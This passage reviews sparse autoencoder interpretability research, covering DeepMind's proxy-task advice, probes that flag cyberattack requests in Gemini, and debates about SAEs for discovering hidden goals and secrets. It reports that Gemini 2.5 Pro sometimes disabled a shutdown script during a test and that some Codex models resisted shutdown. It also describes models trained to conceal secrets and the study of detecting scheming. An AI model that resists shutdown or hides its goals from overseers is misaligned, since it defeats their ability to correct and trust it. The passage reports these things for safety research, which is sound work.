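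Its main recommendation is to use proxy tasks. Researchers start from a safety aim that they cannot test yet, such as finding hidden goals in a powerful future model, and choose a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards it. For example, one group can train a hidden goal into a model and another group can try to discover it. A proxy task is worth using only if success would convince the researchers that they were closer to that aim. It can also mislead them, because a lie detector that recognises only explicit statements of an intention to lie could score very well on a test and still miss real deception.

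The team also advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and to develop something more complex only when those fail. The team had done this when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down during a test in which it was solving maths problems. The chain of thought suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. Once the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to study its internals. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

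SAEs are the Google DeepMind team's main example of research that lacked a proxy task. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured its progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. In hindsight, it considered this a serious mistake. Zero error would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and nobody knew what people could do with an SAE that had a smaller error. The team learned more from practical tests, such as the one on harmful requests. It mentions a counterexample, a study in which SAEs seemed to make better classifiers for personal information, although other classifiers did better on English-only data.

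The same criticism applies to Engels's papers on dark matter and Switch SAEs, which were largely about reconstruction error.

SAEs did better at discovery. While studying hallucinations, researchers supervised by the team came across latents whose activity depends on whether the model knows facts about the person or thing in the text. Steering with these latents could make a model invent an answer instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to a simple question. These results did not depend on anyone's interpretation of the labels. The team concluded that SAEs are a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset for it. In the team's opening example, researchers at Anthropic used a simple steering direction to reduce a model's awareness of being tested, and SAEs did no better.

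Kantamneni and Engels had reached a similar view in March 2025. The team also remained interested in SAE research with a concrete safety goal, such as finding evidence that a model is secretly working against its developers.

### A new release of SAEs

Later that month Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a large new collection of SAEs and related tools for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the interpretability team acknowledged that it had made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, but said it hoped the tools would be useful to others. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), explains the release as a response to "a surge of recent work using SAEs" to study how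 models carry out complex behaviour. Engels is not one of the paper's authors.

The new SAEs use the Matryoshka method and a penalty that prevents latents from being active on very many tokens. Smith and colleagues had tried a similar penalty in March but were unsure whether it was a good idea, because some of the frequently active latents might represent something real in the model. Sun and Stolfo later found that some do.

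### Probes in Gemini

In the March post, the team predicted that linear probes could monitor for unsafe behaviour with little computation. By January 2026, DeepMind was using probes in its products. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* how they developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such probes need very little extra computation because Gemini already computes the activations when it reads a prompt.

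Long prompts were the main difficulty. In the tests, a harmful request could appear alongside hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. Training on such prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. They began with the attention probe, the weighted average over tokens that Kantamneni and colleagues had used as a baseline. In a long prompt, the ordinary tokens can swamp the few that matter. The probe they selected averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result:

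$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $a_j$ is its weight. Suppose ten neighbouring tokens in a prompt of 1,000 score 5, the rest score −1, and all weights are equal. The average over the whole prompt is −0.94, which looks harmless, but the highest ten-token average is 5. The full version uses ten sets of weights and first passes each activation through a small neural network.

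The weighted error in the following table combines nine test sets. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Weighted error | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 2.04% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to classify | 2.21% | 13.42% | 0.2% |
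| Attention probe, with long prompts in training | 2.38% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Ten-token attention probe | 2.64% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe | 6.18% | 99.13% | 0.5% |

The ten-token probe performed nearly as well as the two large language models (LLMs) at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When it passed the 8% of prompts it was least sure about to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide. The linear probe, which was nearly perfect on harmful intent in the March experiment, missed almost every attack in long prompts, so its earlier success does not extend to every kind of unfamiliar data.

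All the classifiers still had trouble with disguised requests. When another model had rewritten the attacks to hide them, the ten-token probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes DeepMind now uses in Gemini. None of the 16 classifiers in their main comparison used an SAE, so the results show how well probes can work without one but not whether an SAE would have helped.

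### When Engels would use a probe

In a short forum post from 2026, Engels wrote that for most classification tasks "you should use an LLM, not a probe". He listed four situations in which he thinks probes are sometimes better:

- **Efficiency:** a probe is extremely cheap and fast when it runs on the activations of a model that is already in use.
- **Safety:** a model's answers may be unreliable on questions such as whether it is being deceptive or knows that it is being tested.
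- **Elicitation:** the model has the relevant knowledge, but it is hard to find a prompt that draws out exactly what the user wants. Training examples can convey this to a probe.
- **Calibration:** the model has the knowledge but reports its confidence in it badly.

Engels does not mention SAEs in this post, but his argument weakens the case for SAE probes. An SAE probe would usually have to beat a well-prompted LLM as well as the baselines in the 2025 study. The four exceptions don't clearly favour SAEs either, because a linear probe is just as independent of the model's self-reports and also learns categories from examples.

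### Engels's other work in 2026

Engels also relied on a simple tool in a paper he led in June 2026, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026). The team studied a model that drafts a whole block of text and then revises it in up to 48 steps. Between steps the model passes on vectors that people cannot read directly, so some of its reasoning might be hidden. The researchers used the logit lens, a method from 2020 that translates a vector into the tokens it most strongly predicts. When they kept only the information about tokens with a probability above 3%, the model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of those tokens matched or resembled words at or near the same place in the final text.

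The logit lens suits this model unusually well because the model makes these vectors by averaging the vectors of likely tokens. The researchers struggled to get the logit lens to work on the layers in between. If simple methods stop working on future models, Engels and colleagues hope to use activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in ordinary sentences, whereas an SAE produces a set of active latents. The paper did not compare any of these tools with SAEs.

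According to MATS, Engels now works on post-training science, the study of how the later stages of training shape a model, and on alignment stress testing, the search for weaknesses in a model's alignment. His latest published judgement on SAEs appears to date from December 2025, when he and the team signed the view that SAEs are good for discovery but usually not for studying a known concept.

SAEs now have simple competitors even in discovery. In a 2026 research update, Engels and other members of the team report that "extremely simple agents" (LLMs that can plan and carry out a series of steps) reliably find interesting differences in behaviour between models. These agents may not find the same things as an SAE, which analyses a model's internal activations, but researchers who use SAEs to compare two models can now test them against this simple baseline.

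## The case for SAEs, and where the two sides disagree

Engels and his co-authors saw little evidence that current SAEs were useful, and they consider SAEs better suited to discovery than to studying a known concept. Neither claim implies that SAEs are useless or that no future version could succeed, but several of the arguments for SAEs are responses only to those stronger claims.

### What SAEs offer that probes do not

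To train a probe, someone must first think of a property and collect labelled examples of it. An SAE produces tens of thousands of candidate concepts that nobody had to name beforehand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) base their defence of SAEs on this difference. Their paper was first called *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* and later renamed *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. In classification, steering and unlearning, the researcher supplies the concept. Peng and colleagues think it unsurprising that SAEs do worse than baselines on these tasks, since a reconstruction loses information and language models are trained to follow prompts. When researchers are instead looking for concepts they don't yet know, most baselines cannot list candidates.

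One of their examples comes from Anthropic, where researchers used a close relative of the SAE to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, and further interventions confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme. To find this with a probe, a researcher would have needed a lucky guess to look for "rabbit" at that point in the text.

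Errors also do less damage in discovery. Suppose a latent for protests is inactive on half of all headlines about protests. A classifier built on it would be poor, but a researcher could still get from it the idea that protest headlines attract clicks. The researcher could then have a language model label whether each headline is about protests, and test the idea without the SAE. In an earlier study, Movva and colleagues used SAE latents to generate hypotheses of this kind. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found them more helpful.

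The distinction between known and unknown concepts is less sharp than Peng and colleagues suggest. Engels used an SAE to find the punctuation cue in the dataset of human and AI-written texts when it was still an unknown concept, and an ordinary probe then found it too. Peng and colleagues acknowledge a growing number of good results for SAEs on known concepts, so they offer the distinction as a guide to where SAEs are strongest rather than a strict rule.

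### Whether the tasks were a fair test

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to DeepMind's choice of task in an exchange with Neel Nanda on X. He copied the exchange into the comments under the March 2025 post. Like Till, he argued that even a perfect SAE might not give better classifiers on unfamiliar data. He thought the experiment really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts.

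Nanda answered that the experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind, along with other failed applications and known defects in SAEs. He also thought the size of the gap between the SAE probe and the linear probe mattered, because a large gap suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts. He agreed that the tasks could be much better and asked for suggestions.

Marks accepted that the defects count against SAEs. But he thinks that when SAEs lose to a method that involves no interpretability, in which he includes a linear probe used purely as a classifier, researchers should lower their expectations of interpretability as a whole. His objection therefore does little to support using SAEs for classification.

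He also described a test he would consider fair, in which a person reads the latents' labels and decides which latents a classifier may use. Marks and colleagues had tried this on a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies, after training it on data in which profession and gender were correlated. They reduced the bias by removing latents related to gender, without labelled data that separated gender from profession. Simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks says this made him less confident that the method will work on harder cases, though he still thinks few other techniques could be applied to them. Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise often, because researchers could put the same effort into collecting the missing data.

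Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had already run a test close to Marks's fair test. They used o1 to discard latents with irrelevant labels, which recovered only a little of the lost accuracy. A careful person might choose better than o1 did. Still, Marks's objection mainly limits what the probing results can show about how well SAEs capture a model's concepts. It doesn't affect Engels's narrower claim that SAE probes bring no consistent practical advantage.

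### Whether discovery counts as practical use

Marks had also worked on an auditing game, in which auditors try to find a model's hidden goal. DeepMind's team later gave a similar exercise as an example of a proxy task. An SAE can help an auditor by showing which latents are active when the model behaves oddly. The auditor can then use those latents' labels and example texts to decide where to look next. Smith and colleagues listed auditing among the more promising uses of SAEs. However, Marks reports that semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by their meaning, was a good baseline.

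Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made a more systematic comparison. Marks and Nanda are both among the co-authors. They trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed instructions written in an encoded form, and a third tailored its advice to the user's gender. A smaller language model then acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret. For the SAE method, the researchers ranked latents by

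$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is the latent's average strength on selected tokens of the prompt and $d_f$ is how often it is active in general. At equal strength, a latent that is active on one token in 1,000 scores three times as high as one that is active on one in ten, which pushes uninformative latents down the list.

SAEs and the logit lens both consistently improved the auditor's guesses. But the best methods needed no access to the model's internals. In the most effective one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. The auditor also knew what kind of secret to look for, so the task was easier than open-ended discovery.

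The latents for known and unknown entities are a more striking discovery, though the comparison is weaker. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each latent by the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones, and reversed the subtraction to find latents for unknown entities. To find a general signal of knowledge, they then picked the latents with the highest minimum score across the four types, so a latent that scored 0.6 on all four would beat one that scored 0.9 on three and 0.2 on the fourth.

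When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The SAEs were trained on the base model, but their latents also changed the chat version's behaviour, which suggests that chat training reused an existing mechanism. The main steering test used random latents as the comparison. The researchers had already sorted the entities into known and unknown, so they could have computed a direction from those labels without an SAE. Comparing the latents with that direction would show how much the SAE contributed.

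In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with language models at discovering differences between sets of texts. The paper's co-authors include Lewis Smith and Nanda, who had both co-written DeepMind's March post. The researchers fed texts to Llama 3.3 70B, recorded which of about 65,000 SAE latents were active anywhere in each text, and looked for latents much more common in one set of texts than in another. In the baselines, a language model compared pairs of texts, and the researchers then summarised or clustered the differences it proposed. A language model checked every difference proposed by either method against the texts.

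The SAE method found larger differences on average than the baselines, which cost two to eight times as much. For example, it found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. In another test, Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found the combinations, but the language model did not find them consistently when the order of the texts changed.

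This is the best evidence that SAEs can beat a baseline at discovery. However, the task was to analyse text, and Llama was used only to read it, so the results provide little evidence about whether SAEs reveal how a model works. The SAE method also relied on a language model to relabel latents and summarise the findings. The baselines followed a fixed procedure, unlike the simple agents that Engels and his colleagues later found effective at comparing models.

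Even people who value discovery disagree about how much it matters. Nanda called it cool but was unsure whether it should be the field's central focus. Marks guessed that finding unexpected problems accounts for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. These results are evidence against the view that SAEs have no use at all, but none of them contradicts Engels.

### Whether better SAEs would succeed

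One of the clearest results against SAEs comes from steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested two Gemma 2 models on 500 concepts taken from the published labels of SAE latents, with 144 training examples per concept. To steer with an SAE, the researchers added the latent's direction to the model's activations. A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero, while scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

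The table shows averages over both models. Difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. LoRA is low-rank adaptation, the method Chen, Engels and Tegmark used, applied here as a light form of fine-tuning.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
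| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Poor labels explain most of the SAEs' trouble with detection. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples rather than the labels to choose a latent, the SAEs' AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. This did not improve steering. SAEs still steered better than linear probes, so not every simple method beat them.

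Jørgensen and Hansen replied in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) that AxBench had underrated SAEs. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents whose activity predicted a tag. They dropped rare tags, as well as latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. Steering with these latents scored about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench on several forums, though prompting still did better.

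LoRA's score comes from the 500 concepts that AxBench gave every method, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure picks the concepts that its latents represent best, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. The reply does show that some latents steer much better than the AxBench average, and that labelled data can help to find them. But that would help someone steer towards a particular concept only if a good latent for it exists. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

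They also found that sparsity made little difference. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which studied 90 SAEs, had linked interpretable latents to better steering, especially in very sparse SAEs. These results leave it unclear which changes to SAE training would help.

Results on artificial data are also mixed, and they depend heavily on the SAE's design. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the same number of latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs reproduced 71% of the variance. In the current version of the paper, three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while the TopK SAE recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none.

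On real activations, mostly from Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose latent directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The constrained versions scored nearly as well as ordinary SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

"Close to random" is a looser condition than it sounds, because the directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, that is enough for a direction to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a learned feature, whereas two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With the directions completely fixed, one type of SAE reproduced 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and another scored about 0.6 instead of 0.73 on editing. Probing accuracy barely changed, probably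 because some of the tens of thousands of latents will match any given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs. This criticism doesn't apply to Engels's main result, because he compared SAE probes with methods that use no SAE.

The benchmarks also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin repeated the tests in SAEBench with different random seeds, tracked their scores during training, and ran versions of them on artificial data with known features. Two tests failed badly. Some of their scores fell as the SAEs trained, and the test for removing spurious correlations ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. The gain that Chen, Engels and Tegmark reported on that test is therefore weak evidence of a better SAE.

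The probing test that Chanin rates as the most reliable uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues. Its scores varied by only about 0.2% between repeated runs, though it can still miss small improvements. Defenders of SAEs can fairly say that nobody has shown the failures to be permanent, but Engels never said they were. His claim is about current SAEs, and it would take a practical success to overturn it.

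### Whether practical tasks are the right measure

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, questions whether research should have to be useful for today's tasks. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but wrote the post as a personal opinion. He wants to understand neural networks fully, and compares this to using a proper debugger instead of printing out a program's values one at a time. Understanding a model's mechanism could reveal whether it is scheming, which its outward behaviour may not. He also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones. Researchers who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working.

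Gao still wants to measure how well explanations work. He proposes replacing a model's activations with ones simulated from the researchers' explanations, and checking whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to start with weaker ones. As a sign of progress, he cites a 2022 study in which explaining one simple behaviour took more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it does this by training new models that are easier to interpret. That approach doesn't use SAEs, so its success would support ambitious interpretability without showing that SAEs are useful.

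One sceptical commenter replied that nobody can fully understand an AI system because it contains too much detail for a person to hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If the goal is only a more reliable answer, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter still wanted most of this research to continue, partly because it may carry over better to future systems. Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that pragmatic methods are limited because the more developers rely on a signal from inside a model, the more they encourage the model to hide it.

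Marks is closer to DeepMind than to Gao on this question. He thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough and partial interpretability should be useful already. Smith and colleagues reasoned similarly when they chose to test SAEs on a practical task. Marks adds that people who hoped SAEs would accurately list everything in a model have good reason to be disappointed.

A more general argument is that researchers should follow their curiosity because nobody can predict which research will lead to breakthroughs. Gao calls open-ended exploration "disproportionately effective" at producing them. Kantamneni and Engels had largely granted this when they wrote that many scientific advances took years to prove useful. But the argument applies equally to every promising method, so it isn't a reason to choose SAEs in particular. Google DeepMind addressed its advice to researchers who share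 its goals and asked for more pragmatic work "on the margin", which is compatible with people like Gao continuing to explore.
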